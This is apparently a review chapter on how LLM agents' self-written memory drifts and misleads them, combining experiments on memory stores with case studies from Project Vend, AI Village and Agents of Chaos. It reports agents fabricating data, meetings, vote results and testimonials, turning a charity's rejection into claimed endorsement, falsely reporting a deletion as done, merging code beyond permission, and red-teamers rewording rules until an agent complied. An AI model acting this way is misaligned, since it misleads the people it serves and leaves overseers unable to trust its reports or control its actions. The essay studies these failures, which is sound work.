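In 1,024 attempts, Kimi K3 never followed a planted memory item that told it, without giving a reason, to use the worse tool. But the lessons it wrote itself still produced an effect of 12.5 points.

Bad decisions that happened to turn out well caused no comparable problem. After the worse tool succeeded by luck, models chose it again in 0.4% of cases with the lesson and 0.3% with the irrelevant item. The instructions may partly explain the difference. ReasoningBank has a separate prompt for failures, with instructions to provide "concrete, actionable recovery procedures", and a model that must supply a procedure will produce one even when nothing needs fixing. When Nakayashiki added three sentences telling the writer to judge the decision by what was known beforehand, the share choosing the worse tool after a failure fell from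 11.6% to 7.5%. Using a single prompt for both outcomes, which allowed the writer to answer that nothing needed to change, lowered it to 3.1%.

Each lesson in this experiment was read once, and no model carried out the next run. In practice, the next run would produce another lesson.

### A store that the agent fills by itself

In *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) had an agent repeatedly read from and add to a store that began with ten records about an invented company. In the main experiment, one record had the correct value for some figure and the other nine had that value with one digit wrong. At each step, software drew eight records at random, the agent answered a plain question about the figure, and the software added the answer to the store as a new record. The store was append-only, so after 150 steps it held 160 records, all but the first ten written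 by the agent.

Two runs of Gemma 3 27B ended very differently, although the first draw in each contained seven false records and one true one. In one run, the agent's first answer was correct, it wrote the truth in 148 of its 150 answers, and 6.9% of the records in its store were false at the end. In the other, the agent repeated the false value, never wrote the truth, and ended with 99.4% of its records false. The two runs concerned different invented companies, which may have contributed to the difference.

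Chen and colleagues describe a model's part in this process with a copy function, γ(φ), which is the probability that the agent answers falsely when a share φ of the records it has just retrieved are false. They measured it by counting false answers. For example, if four of the eight retrieved records were false on 50 occasions, and the agent answered falsely on 20 of those occasions, then γ(0.5) = 0.4.

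Let f be the false share of a store with n records, and let g be the probability that the next answer is false, averaged over all the draws that could occur. A false answer raises f by (1 − f)/(n + 1), and a true answer lowers it by f/(n + 1). The expected change is therefore:

[g(1 − f) − (1 − g)f]/(n + 1) = (g − f)/(n + 1)

The share of false records in the store tends to rise when the share of false records among the agent's new ones is higher than the share already there. This gives a simple threshold for a store that starts with almost no false records. Suppose one of n records is false and the software draws k records at a time.

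1. The draw includes the false record with probability k/n.
2. If it does, the agent copies the falsehood with probability c, so the next answer is false with probability ck/n.
3. The current false share is 1/n.
4. The share is expected to grow if ck/n is greater than 1/n, which means that c is greater than 1/k.

With eight records per draw, the threshold is 1/8. If an agent repeats a false record more than 12.5% of the time when the other seven are correct, the falsehood will tend to spread. The threshold is this low because the false record can be copied in every draw that includes it.

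Chen and colleagues checked the rule in runs that began with one false record out of ten. The rule gave the correct direction of change in 353 of 360 runs about real facts and in 39 of 40 about invented ones. They measured c during the same runs, so the result supports their explanation of the drift but isn't a forecast.

### Why runs end near one edge or the other

When nine of the ten starting records were false, few runs ended in the middle. Five models with 8 to 27 billion parameters each did 44 runs:

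| Final false share of the store | Runs out of 220 |
|---|---|
| Up to about 31% | 39 |
| Between about 31% and 51% | 8 |
| About 51% or more | 173 |

The average final share was 79%, but only 18 runs ended within ten percentage points of it. An operator who knew only the average would have a poor idea of what any single agent's store looked like, and one clean trial would be weak evidence about the next.

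The edges arise because a model was more likely to answer falsely when it retrieved more false records, and its false answers made later draws more likely to include false records. A string of true answers had the opposite effect. To check this, Chen and colleagues replaced the model with a simulated reader that answered falsely 30% of the time regardless of what it retrieved. More than a third of its runs finished with between 35% and 50% of the store false. The models' runs rarely ended in that range.

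A model's average tendency did not determine which edge it would reach. Four of the five models started with g below f, so their stores should have become cleaner on average, yet most of their runs ended with a false majority. In 12 of the first 15 runs, the direction of change after about two steps matched the final outcome. The small size of the store doesn't by itself explain why the outcome was usually settled so early. A single answer does matter more among ten records than among 150, but Chen and colleagues calculated that a run could in principle still reach either edge until step 49. They have no other explanation yet.

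They expected larger models to do better and predicted that fewer than half of the runs with them would end with a false majority. But all 20 runs with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 14 of 20 with GPT-4o ended with one. Neither model is among the newest, and Nakayashiki's experiment suggests that some recent models read more carefully.

### The ceiling and what verified records do to it

Because nothing leaves the store, the true records in it put a limit on how false it can become:

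highest possible false share = (false records at the start + writes)/(records at the start + writes + verified records added)

"Writes" are the agent's own answers, which the formula assumes are all false. Verified records are true entries that someone adds from outside the loop. With ten starting records, nine of them false, and 150 writes, the ceiling on the share of false records is (9 + 150)/(10 + 150) = 159/160, or 99.4%. Several runs reached this ceiling, ending with 159 false records and the one original true record.

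Adding 40 verified records lowers the ceiling to 159/200, or 79.5%. Chen and colleagues tested 45 verified records, not 40, and for 45 the same formula gives 159/205, or 77.6%.

A draw of eight records includes a true one only 5% of the time when there is one among 160, but about 85% of the time when there are 41 among 200. The agent would still usually see more false records than true ones, so verified records give it a chance to notice the conflict but don't guarantee the right answer.

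A store can contain the truth while the agent keeps missing it, and this also affects how to test a store. Chen and colleagues built stores that were 90% false and asked each question eight times, with a fresh draw each time. The model Phi-4 was right 23% of the time on a single draw, but for 75% of the questions at least one of the eight answers was right. An operator who asks only once might conclude that the information is gone. Asking repeatedly with different draws would reveal that the store contradicts itself, but not which answer to believe.

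### Early checks, a majority rule and source labels

The timing of verified records doesn't change the ceiling, but it does change how likely a run is to approach it. Chen and colleagues added the same number of verified records at the start, evenly throughout, or at the end, and the table shows the percentage of runs that ended with a false majority in each case. Without any verified records, 47% of runs did.

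| Verified records | All early | Spread evenly | All late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 27% | 40% |
| 15 | 20% | 33% | 40% |
| 45 | 7% | 20% | 47% |

Adding 15 true records at the start, when nine of ten records are false, lowers the false share from 90% to 36% (nine of 25). Adding the same 15 at the end, when 159 of 160 are false, lowers it only to 91% (159 of 175). Early records also change what the agent reads before it has written much itself. Each figure in the table comes from only 15 runs, so a difference of one or two runs between cells means little, but the order held when the researchers repeated the test with 220 runs for each schedule and larger numbers of verified records.

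These results suggest that an agent that builds on its own entries should check the first few against the bank's records right away, before other notes depend on them. A human bookkeeper can reasonably wait until the end of the month to reconcile accounts.

The second intervention was a consistency gate. The software saved an answer only if it agreed with the majority of the records the agent had just retrieved. This helped, or at least did no harm, when one starting record in ten was false. When nine in ten were false, the gate rejected the agent's corrections because they disagreed with the majority, and it saved the agent's mistakes. Three models' stores ended 73%, 75% and 93% false without the gate, and all three ended above 99% false with it. Chen and colleagues did not test the more elaborate rules some products use, which also weigh factors such as how recent an entry is.

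The researchers also labelled each record with its source. This cut the copying rate from 80% to 22% in one model but raised it from 31% to 58% in another. It reduced the number of falsely dominated stores in only two of five models. Labels helped when the researchers made them correspond to which records were true. Scrambled labels, which carried no information, produced results closer to those of deliberately misleading labels than to those of accurate ones.

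The agent writes both true and false records, so a label such as "copied from the bank's reply" would be more useful than "written by the agent". This holds only if the harness adds the label and the agent can't attach it to its own conclusions. Kwon's result with the false official source shows why this matters.

### How much depends on the invented facts and the random draw

A model can't already know a figure about an invented company, so it has little reason to doubt what it retrieves. Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with the capitals of 36 real places. When all eight retrieved records were false, models repeated the falsehood 71% of the time for the places they knew least about and 41% of the time for those they knew best, compared with 100% for invented facts. The main experiment therefore overstates how often models copy false records about public knowledge. The status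 of invoice 118 is closer to the invented case, since no model learned it in training.

The way the software selects records had an even larger effect. Many real systems rank records by how closely they resemble the question instead of drawing them at random. In a smaller test with two models, ranking cut the share of runs with a false majority from 53% to 3% when one in ten starting records was false, but raised it from 93% to 100% when nine in ten were false. In a preliminary check, the ranking had returned the same eight records at every step, so it kept returning whichever kind of record was most common at the start.

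Ranking could not favour the true record in this experiment because the question didn't contain the disputed digit, so true and false records matched it equally well. Similarly, a question about invoice 118 would match a record marked "paid" as well as one marked "rejected". Harnesses that load the same opening lines of a memory file in every session probably resemble the ranked version more than the random one. If so, the first entries would matter a great deal.

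The ceiling also assumes that records are never deleted or overwritten. An agent that can edit its files can remove a false entry, but it can also remove the last remaining true one.

### A diary reader also meets the world

Rereading a diary can mislead a person in similar ways. Someone who has forgotten an event may read an entry, repeat it in a later one, and eventually find several entries that seem to agree. But between readings, a person can discover an error by acting on it. Twin Otto, whose notebook gives the wrong street for the museum, walks to 51st Street and finds no museum there. Chen and colleagues describe their loop as having "no environment and no second agent", so their agent can't discover errors this way. The verified records are the only part of the experiment that provides an outside check on what the agent wrote.

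A working agent often gets information about the world through its tools, but whether this corrects a false note depends partly on what the note leads the agent to do. Twin Otto's mistake sends him to the place where he will discover it. But an agent that believes the note "Invoice 118 was paid on Tuesday" has no reason to look at the bank's records. Similarly, an agent that follows a lesson to avoid the better tool collects no more evidence that the tool works. People make such mistakes too. A diarist who writes that a restaurant is terrible may never go back to find out that it has a new cook. But she may walk past and see a crowd, or hear about it from a friend, whereas an agent seldom learns anything by chance.

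The correction also has to reach later readers. Twin Otto can cross out "51st" and will probably remember the wasted trip. A person who has just gone to the wrong building gives that experience more weight than one record among many. But if an agent adds one correct record to a store in which 159 of 160 records are false, a random draw of eight will include at least one true record only about 10% of the time.

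### Agents that imitate their past work

Task outcomes are one way for an agent to get information from outside its own records. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, studied agents that save each task and what they did, and later retrieve similar tasks as examples. One agent wrote code to answer questions about medical records, another planned a car's path, and a third identified attacks on a network. Most of the experiments used GPT-4o mini.

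Xiong and colleagues found that the more closely a new task resembled a retrieved one, the more closely the agent's output resembled the old output. They call this experience-following. It helps when the old output was good, but when it wasn't, the agent repeats the mistake. They compared four rules for what to save, and the table gives the percentage of tasks each agent got right.

| What the agent saved | Medical records | Driving | Network attacks |
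|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond a fixed set of starting examples | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Everything it did | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Work that a language model approved | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Work that matched the known right answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Agents that saved everything did worse than agents that learned nothing new, though the difference was clear in only two of the three tasks. The best rule for deciding what to save compared the work with an answer from outside the agent. Having a language model approve the work gave mixed results. It nearly doubled the score on medical records, but the driving agent still did worse than it did with the fixed examples.

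To test whether saved errors were responsible, Xiong and colleagues gave the driving agent the same examples but replaced its past outputs with the correct paths. The agent performed better from the start. The gap between the two versions then widened over time when the agent saved everything or saved whatever a language model approved, as one would expect if errors were causing further errors.

Deleting old examples also required a good way to judge the agent's work. The researchers removed examples that had repeatedly led to poor work. When they judged the work against known answers, the network agent's score rose from 63.3% to 67.7%. When a language model judged it, the score fell from 60.7% to 53.1%.

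These agents came nowhere near the 99% falsehood in the experiment by Chen and colleagues. They began with good examples and worked on many different tasks, each of which supplied new information. The comparison suggests that new tasks limit the damage from a store that agents write themselves, but don't remove it.

### Reliability over a deployment

Agents can also lose or confuse information they recorded correctly. In *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026) introduce AgingBench, which tests an agent's memory over 50 to 200 sessions. They planted facts in simulated conversations, later changed some, and regularly asked the agent about them. The model's weights stayed fixed, so any decline came from the memory or from how the agent used it.

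They divide the decline into four kinds. Compression loses a detail during writing or rewriting. Interference leaves the detail in the store but surrounds it with similar entries, such as other invoices from the same supplier. Revision errors occur when the agent gives an outdated value. Maintenance losses follow an event such as replacing the model that manages the memory. The table shows these losses for a few of the combinations they tested. Revision errors are given as the share of changed facts that the agent answered with an old value, and the other losses are in percentage points.

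| Type of memory and model | Compression | Interference | Revision | Maintenance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes the model manages itself, GPT-4o mini | 76 | 17 | 50% | −21 |
| Notes the model manages itself, Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1 | 3 | 4% | 0 |
| Repeatedly consolidated memory, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30 | 59 | 25% | 64 |
| Repeatedly consolidated memory, Claude Haiku 5.5 | 88 | 23 | 13% | −4 |
| Search over the original text, Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0 | 29 | 56% | 0 |

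A negative maintenance figure means that more facts survived after the replacement than without it. The second row shows that Claude Haiku 5.5 lost almost nothing over 50 sessions when it wrote its own notes. But when it had to keep rewriting a consolidated memory, it lost far more facts than the older Claude Haiku 4.5 did. Keeping the original text avoided compression, but the agent then often found an old version of a fact and missed the current one. For invoice 118, it might retrieve "accepted" and overlook Thursday's "rejected".

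To locate a failure, Zhu and colleagues asked the same questions under three conditions. A₁ is the agent's normal accuracy. For A₂, they replaced its search with one that always found the relevant entries in its store. For A₃, they gave it the relevant passages from the original conversations. The total error then splits into three parts:

1 − A₁ = (1 − A₃) + (A₃ − A₂) + (A₂ − A₁)

Zhu and colleagues divide an agent's errors into errors in using the evidence, writing it down, and finding it. Suppose an accounts agent wrongly tells a supplier that invoice 118 is paid. If it gives the same answer with the bank's reply in front of it, better storage won't help. If it answers correctly from the bank's reply but not from its own notes, the error is in the notes. Zhu and colleagues treat this division only as a guide to where to look, because the stages can affect one another. They mostly leave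 the redesign of memory systems to others.

AgingBench doesn't test the full cycle that Chen and colleagues studied, because the agent's answers to the test questions never enter its memory. Its main questions are also easier than real work because they ask directly for a fact, so the agent knows what to look for. When Zhu and colleagues requested a task that depended on the fact, such as drafting an email, accuracy fell across the memory systems they tried. Most of the failed drafts still looked complete. Some had a placeholder or left the value out, and others used a value that belonged to something else. The agent asked the user for the missing information in only a minority of the wrong replies.

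## What long-running agents did with their own notes

Zhu and colleagues planted every fact in AgingBench, so they could check each answer. Agents that run a shop or handle email for weeks deal with customers, faulty tools and each other, and nobody has a list of the right answers. Several groups have watched agents do such work and published what happened to the agents' notes.

These reports are case studies. A single well-documented case proves that a failure can happen, and timestamped logs can show how it unfolded. Readers can't tell how common the failure is, because observers pick striking episodes and don't count the uneventful days. Causes are also hard to establish, because the model, its instructions, its tools and the people around it all differ between cases.

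### A meeting that never took place

In spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for paying. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend*, the agent, nicknamed Claudius, could search the web, set prices and talk to customers on Slack. It also kept notes, because the shop's full history would not have fit in its context window.

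On the afternoon of 31 March, the agent referred to a conversation with Sarah at Andon Labs about restocking. No one named Sarah worked there. When an employee pointed this out, the agent threatened to find another restocking service. Overnight, it claimed to have signed the original contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the home address of the cartoon family in The Simpsons. The next morning, it promised to deliver products itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When employees objected that a language model can't wear clothes, it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team.

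The agent eventually realized that it was April Fool's Day. Its notes then described a meeting that never took place, in which the security team told it that somebody had modified it as a joke to believe it was a real person. The agent gave this explanation to the baffled staff and went back to running the shop.

The note used an invented event to support a true conclusion, that the agent was not a person. Mistakes like this are hard to catch because nothing goes wrong straight away. An instance that read the note would run the shop normally while believing that the security team had tampered with it. The staff knew the note was false only because they knew there had been no meeting.

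Anthropic does not know what set off the episode or how the agent recovered. It mentions that parts of the setup were deceptive, such as telling the agent it was using email when it was on Slack.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase in which Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5 ran the shop. The agent now had software for tracking customers and orders, and its inventory system always showed what it had paid for each item. These facts no longer depended on what the agent chose to write down. Loss-making weeks became rare, but the model, the instructions and the tools had all changed, so we can't attribute the improvement to better records alone.

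Anthropic also gave Claudius a manager, an agent called Seymour Cash that ran on the same model. The manager refused more than 100 requests to treat customers leniently but approved about eight times as many. Staff sometimes found in the morning that the two agents had been chatting all night about "eternal transcendence". After one conversation of almost 13 hours, Claudius listed "27 notes chronicling ultimate journey" among its achievements, which suggests that an agent can produce many records that contain little about its work.

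By June 2026, the project had expanded beyond offices into AI-run stores and cafes, according to *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

### Placeholders that turned into facts

Claudius worked mostly alone at first, whereas the many agents in the AI Village share a group chat, and each has its own computer and memory file. AI Digest, a project that tracks what AI systems can do, started the Village in April 2025 with four agents that ran for two hours a day. By the time Kozobarich, an outside observer, wrote *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, it had grown to 27 agents running eight hours a day. The agents usually get a new goal each Monday but rarely leave, according to AI Digest's *How the AI Village works*, so observers can follow the same agent for months.

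After about 40 actions, an agent has to select what to keep and add it to its memory file. The next session starts with that file in the prompt. If the file gets too long, the agent writes a shorter version.

OpenAI's model o3 started with an empty memory file and was asked to open a Twitter account. It got stuck and proposed a made-up name and password as placeholders. In *What Do We Tell the Humans?*, Tekofsky suspected that o3 would lose the fact that these were placeholders when it shortened its memory, and looked for other cases in which it had invented data and later treated the data as real. Tekofsky reports finding "a lot" of them and says that no other agent in the Village did this.

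Some of these inventions were easy to believe. When o3 could not find the data it needed for a task, it wrote "synthetic" data into its memory. It also made up a person called Alex Doe when asked to make a personal website.

In Kwon's experiments, memory products removed words such as "probably". A word such as "synthetic" could disappear in the same way, which makes Tekofsky's explanation plausible. However, the Village had no version of o3 that kept its full history, so nobody can say how many of these mistakes came from shortening the memory file.

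### How a rejection became an endorsement

In autumn 2025, the Village agents' goal was to reduce global poverty. Claude Opus 4.1 built a website that helped people check whether they qualified for benefits, and the Claude agents emailed charities to promote it. Only Heifer International answered. According to Tekofsky, two of its representatives declined, one replying to Opus 4.1 and the other to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Kozobarich instead describes a single polite rejection that was probably automated.

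Sonnet 4.5 reasoned that since Heifer had replied, it must have read and reviewed the tool. It told the other agents that the charity had declined but had also "validated" the tool, and that they could use this as "social proof". The claim then grew over dozens of emails:

- Sonnet 4.5 wrote that Heifer found the tool valuable and had tested how fast it loaded. In fact, o3 had done the speed test.
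- Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote that Heifer had fully adopted the tool.
- Claude Sonnet 3.7 added that Heifer had praised its potential for addiction recovery programmes.
- Opus 4.1 wrote that Heifer was deploying it around the world.

Opus 4.1 had understood its own rejection correctly. Its memory file, which was part of every prompt, contained both that rejection and Sonnet 4.5's claim about social proof. Tekofsky looked through the agents' reasoning and found no stated plan to lie or exaggerate.

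In Zhu and colleagues' terms, this was an error in using the evidence. Opus 4.1 had written the rejection down and did not have to search for it. A better memory system would have given it the same two sentences. Telling it to compare them before each email might have helped, but nobody tried this.

A separate batch of emails suggests that the note about social proof doesn't fully explain the exaggeration. The agents had also built a puzzle game and written to journalists and podcasters about it, and no agent had supplied a misleading claim at the start. Most of the Claude agents' emails were accurate at first and became inaccurate after five to ten messages. Opus 4.1 wrote that many teachers already used the game as a warm-up, and Sonnet 3.7 made up testimonials from teachers. The note about Heifer did give the agents a shared starting point, so five of them, including GPT-5, exaggerated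 the same claim.

Gemini 2.5 Pro sent seven emails, all of them truthful. GPT-5 also sent seven, and some included false endorsements. This may reflect a difference between the models, but the sample is too small to rank them.

The harm was limited because the agents had invented most of the addresses. Only a few dozen of the roughly 300 emails in the two projects reached anyone. AI Digest has since told the agents not to send unsolicited email.

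### Logs that did not settle the matter

An agent with a detailed log may still draw the wrong conclusion from it. In one episode Kozobarich describes, Village agents hallucinated a document and spent a day searching for it. When humans told them it did not exist, the agents treated the correction as gaslighting.

The logs accurately recorded that the agents had looked for the document and discussed whether it was real, but that wasn't evidence that the document existed. Similarly, the accounts agent's log could contain 20 mentions of the payment of invoice 118 without showing that the supplier had the money.

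Claude Opus 4.5, running in Claude Code, later included the episode in a history of the Village and called it "a formative moment", when agents chose to trust their shared experience over what people in authority told them. A new agent that read this history would learn that the humans had been wrong.

In another episode, the log recorded the disputed event correctly, but the agents stopped believing it. They were building a role-playing game together, and each day every agent secretly rolled a virtual die. Anyone who rolled a one had to hide a reference to an egg in the code without getting caught. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned in a routine progress update to the group chat that it had rolled a one.

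Opus 4.5 noticed the disclosure at once, but Sonnet 4.5 denied having revealed anything. Claude Opus 4.6 then produced the timestamped log, but Sonnet 4.5 still insisted that the others were confusing its private memory with the public chat. Some agents looked for the message and could not find it. Opus 4.5 apologised for "amplifying unverified information", although it had been right. By the end of the day, the group had lost confidence in its records.

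A human team might also give way to a confident colleague, but a person who had read the message that morning would probably remember reading it. The agents had only the log and the messages in their contexts, so those that couldn't find the entry had little evidence against the denial. Because the game gave everyone a reason to expect deception, the case is a poor guide to ordinary office work.

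In the same game, an agent wrote a false memory entry about another agent. A technical fault had kept the agent that ran in Claude Code from working normally, and the others voted it out as a suspected saboteur. An administrator explained the next day that the fault had been real. The agents acknowledged this but let the vote stand, and even after the correction, one of them wrote in its memory that Claude Code had been "falsely claiming platform issues".

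### Completion reports and the state of the system

The agents in the Village mostly dealt with one another, but in *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), 20 researchers spent two weeks in February 2026 trying to make agents fail. The agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source harness, with Kimi K2.5 or Claude Opus 4.6 as the model. They had email accounts, a chat server and full control of their own files, including their memory and instructions. Before each compaction, the harness reminded them to save important information.

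A researcher emailed Ash, one of the Kimi agents, a fictional password and asked it to keep the secret. Later she asked it to delete the email. Ash had no tool for deleting email, and after some discussion it proposed resetting its whole email setup. She agreed twice. Ash reset the local program, lost access to its mail, and reported that the secret was gone. Its owner then opened the mailbox on the provider's website and found the email still there.

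When the owner asked for a summary of the previous day, Ash published a long post about the incident on a social network for agents, under the heading "nuclear options work". Anyone who read only the post would have concluded that the deletion succeeded. Ash knew that its command had run, but it reported the result the command was meant to have, like a bookkeeper who writes "paid" when the bank has replied "accepted".

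In another test, a researcher complained that Ash had named him in public and demanded that it delete everything about him. Ash removed the names from its memory files and said "the record is gone". But the names were still in the context of the current session, and Ash later admitted to a second researcher in a private conversation that it knew the first researcher. Few people would believe a colleague who claimed to have forgotten something on request, because people can't do that. An agent can delete a file and lose access to its contents after the next reset, so the same claim sounds reasonable from an agent even while the information is still in its context.

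Shapira and colleagues also persuaded Ash to co-write a "constitution" for the chat server with a researcher. Ash saved a link to it in its memory file, but the document was on a website where the researcher could still edit it. The researcher later added "holidays" with special rules, such as a day for trying to get other agents to shut down. Ash refused about half the time at first, and the researcher reworded the rules until it complied. Ash also removed people from the server because a list in the document said they were banned.

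Ash's case closely resembles Gertler's story of the switched notebook. Ash's memory file still had the same link, so comparing the file with an older copy would not have revealed that the linked document had changed. A saved copy of the document's text would have shown the change.

### Two agents and one signal

A third researcher emailed Doug and Mira, two agents that ran on Claude Opus 4.6. He claimed to be their owner and said that an impostor had taken over the owner's email and chat accounts. Both agents suspected a trick. They asked for confirmation through the owner's chat account, and the owner replied that he was still himself. Mira called it "good redundancy" that Doug had caught the attempt too.

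They were right about the email, but the check was worthless. Its value depends on how much more likely the reply would be from the real owner than from a thief:

odds after the reply = odds before × P(reply | account safe) / P(reply | account stolen)

A thief in control of the account would have sent the same reassurance, so receiving it barely changes the odds that the account was stolen. Doug's agreement added little, because both agents had relied on the same account. A phone call to the owner would have been independent evidence, but the agents had no way to make one. When the researcher offered photographs as proof, they reasonably refused them because he controlled those too.

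Shapira and colleagues chose their examples to prove that weaknesses exist and say that they did not try to estimate failure rates. They also ignored OpenClaw's security advice, which warns against letting strangers talk to an agent. Their results therefore give little idea of how a well-configured agent would do. But nobody tricked Ash into making its false report about the email, since the researcher had only asked for something that Ash's tools could not do.

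### Messages an agent did not recognise

Experiments have shown that models are often bad at recognising their own text. Two cases from 2026 show what can happen when an agent fails to recognise its own text while working.

In *Agents of Chaos*, an agent called Flux saw its own earlier messages in the shared chat and thought a second copy of itself had written them. It began posting its source code publicly so that the two could compare. Ash worked out that Flux was reading its own messages but did not tell it. Flux sorted out the confusion by itself after about six minutes.

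A mistake by Claude Opus 4.5 in the AI Village lasted longer. Claude Opus 4.6 had borrowed play money on a prediction market and was under pressure to repay it. On 6 August, a user of the site asked Opus 4.5 to tell Opus 4.6 to send all its money to the lender. Opus 4.5 passed the request on to the other agents and to another user, aydi. Opus 4.6 refused, and Opus 4.5 reported the refusal to two users but not to aydi. The next morning, Opus 4.5 opened its chat with aydi and found messages it did not remember sending. It suspected somebody had hacked or impersonated it.

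*When AIs Enable Each Other's Misperceptions*, by the pseudonymous observer floomf2653, used the Village's timestamped recordings to show that Opus 4.5 had sent the messages. By then, three agents had drafted an article that listed the supposed impersonation as case 66 in a pattern of attacks.

The messages looked foreign partly because the agents' account of the loan had changed overnight. GLM-5.2, which was responsible for the other agents' well-being, had warned of a "coordinated 3-party pressure campaign". Within about half an hour, Opus 4.6 changed an instruction in its memory from ignoring spam to ignoring "ALL PRESSURE from loan campaign". When a message supporting repayment then conflicted with the agents' notes, Opus 4.5 doubted the message rather than the notes.

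floomf2653 also argues that the new line in its memory led Opus 4.6 to break its promise to repay. Its earlier reasoning shows that it meant to pay, and afterwards it refused even when a user offered to cover the full amount. The order of events fits this explanation. But a real hacker had emptied Opus 4.6's account that same afternoon, which could have made it more defensive without any help from GLM-5.2. The recordings settle who sent the messages much better than they settle why Opus 4.6 changed its mind.

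Clive Wearing at least recognised his own handwriting, but Opus 4.5 doubted that it had written the messages in its own account.

### Rules that an agent wrote but did not follow

The notes in these cases described events. Agents also write rules for themselves, and even a correct rule can fail because the agent doesn't keep following it. When a customer asked Claudius why it gave a discount to Anthropic employees, who made up nearly all its customers, Claudius agreed that the discount made little sense and announced an end to discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

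On 25 May 2026, AI Digest gave the Village agents a day to improve their memory. Claude Opus 4.7 looked back at the previous week, when it had twice sent feedback that it had already sent. Its memory had contained a rule to check for its own earlier messages first, but it had not done so. It concluded that "rules in memory don't run themselves" (AI Digest, *Improve your memory!*, 2026).

GPT-5.5 wrote a script that blocked a chat message until the agent had filled in a four-part form. Opus 4.7 moved its seven most important rules into a file to read at the start of every session and put the stories behind them in another file. Several agents cut their memory files to little more than a list of pointers to outside storage, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 shortened its own by 95%. Gemini 3.1 Pro found by trial and error that when the old memory has grown too long, the harness rejects a rewrite of fewer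 than 7,500 characters, a limit the agents had been working under without knowing it.

Most of this account comes from a summary by Claude Sonnet 4.6, which AI Digest warns may contain mistakes. Opus 4.7's diagnosis is better sourced because the page reproduces its message, but it is still an agent's explanation of its own behaviour. The exercise lasted only one day, and nobody tested whether the scripts prevented duplicate messages in the following weeks.

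Anthropic reached a similar conclusion from the second phase of its shop. One of the most useful changes was making Claudius check prices and delivery times with its research tools before answering a customer. Anthropic compares such procedures to an institution's memory, since they keep staff from repeating old mistakes even if nobody remembers the mistakes. The guard in Khan and Lipizzi's experiment worked similarly. But a script can also force a useless step, since the accounts agent may fill in a required "payment confirmed by" field with "my notes".

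Sometimes an agent states a rule but doesn't write it down. In February, after Doug warned Mira that a researcher was probing their files, Mira announced a "lesson learned" and promised to refuse such requests. Shapira and colleagues could not find the lesson in Mira's memory files. Ash had a related problem when an attacker changed his display name to match that of Ash's owner. In a channel where Ash was already suspicious of him, it noticed the trick because his user number had stayed the same. In a new private channel, without that history, Ash believed him and deleted its own memory files on his instructions.

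Writing more does not solve this. Kozobarich found that the Village agents write guides and lists of lessons that no agent opens again. They can also search the Village's history but seldom do.

### Who noticed

| What the agent recorded or reported | Model and date | Evidence against it | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A meeting with the security team | Claude Sonnet 3.7, April 2025 | Staff knew of no meeting | Anthropic |
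| Heifer International's support for a tool | Several Claude models, autumn 2025 | The rejections, one of them in the same memory file | A human reviewer, after the emails had gone out |
| A confidential email was gone | Kimi K2.5, February 2026 | The email on the provider's website | The agent's owner |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 had not revealed its roll | Claude Sonnet 4.5, 2026 | The timestamped chat log | Two other agents, one of which backed down |
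| Somebody had impersonated Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5, August 2026 | Recordings of its own session | An outside observer |

In four of these five cases, a person found the mistake, and in none did the agent find it by rereading its notes. Agents may sometimes correct their own notes, but these fixes are less likely to be reported because they seldom make a good story. Mistakes also go unreported when no evidence exposes them. If Claudius had invented a phone call with a supplier whom nobody at Anthropic or Andon Labs could ask, the note might have passed as true.

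### Corrections that worked

According to Kozobarich, Village agents often notice within a session when something doesn't match what they think they did, and they check their action logs. Problems start after several summaries, when only the conclusion is left, as Barnett's argument suggests.

Agents sometimes check one another as well. When o3 held a vote on whether it should remain the leader of a project, it made up a result in its own favour. Sonnet 3.7 caught this by checking the ballots, which o3 had not written. Nine of the 13 votes were against o3, and it then gave up the position. Sonnet 3.7 also invented testimonials for the puzzle game, so accuracy in one task is weak evidence of accuracy in another.

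A correction can also last in an agent's memory. Gemini 2.5 Pro had come to believe that a hostile intelligence was attacking its computer, and it kept a manifesto with what it called "irrefutable proof". In July 2026, the organisers asked the other agents to help. AI Village's *Saving Gemini* describes how the agents urged it to leave its firewall alone and stop using outdated tools. Once it did, it found that everything worked. The conversation took nine minutes, and the correction was still in its memory a week later.

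The improvement was partial. Gemini 2.5 Pro stopped blaming an enemy but began to blame software bugs for problems that mostly came from its own misplaced clicks. A later profile, AI Digest's *Gemini 2.5 Pro*, says that the model took back its claims of sabotage but that this "didn't hold for long". It is unclear whether this refers to the same correction. *Saving Gemini* is the better evidence for that first week because it reports what was in the memory file, whereas Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote the profile.

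The profile continues into November 2026, when the agents were building a map of the world's AI agents. Gemini 2.5 Pro needed explicit permission to merge changes into the shared code. It merged changes outside its assignment and approved one piece of work after checking three of its 12 items. GPT-6 Astra told it several times to stop, and each time Gemini promised it would. Gemini then announced that it had received a "GO" to publish, but the message was meant for someone else. It admitted the error after reviewing the logs.

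The session list on the same page, which does not depend on the summary, gives this picture some support. Five of Gemini 2.5 Pro's sessions within one hour on 21 November are titled "Proactive MR review" (an MR, or merge request, is a proposed code change). Its memory file at the time listed four of its failed merge requests by number, but described them as a "crucible" that marked the true beginning of its engineering career. An instance that read this would know that it had failed but might still think itself ready to review other agents' work.

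In this account, the newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 4.8, mainly catch mistakes. For months, Opus 4.8 spotted duplicate titles and wrong chapter numbers in Gemini 2.5 Pro's fiction. Both models were checking another agent's work, often with access to the logs or files, which is easier than judging their own notes after a reset.

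## Whether copies and other models can act as independent witnesses

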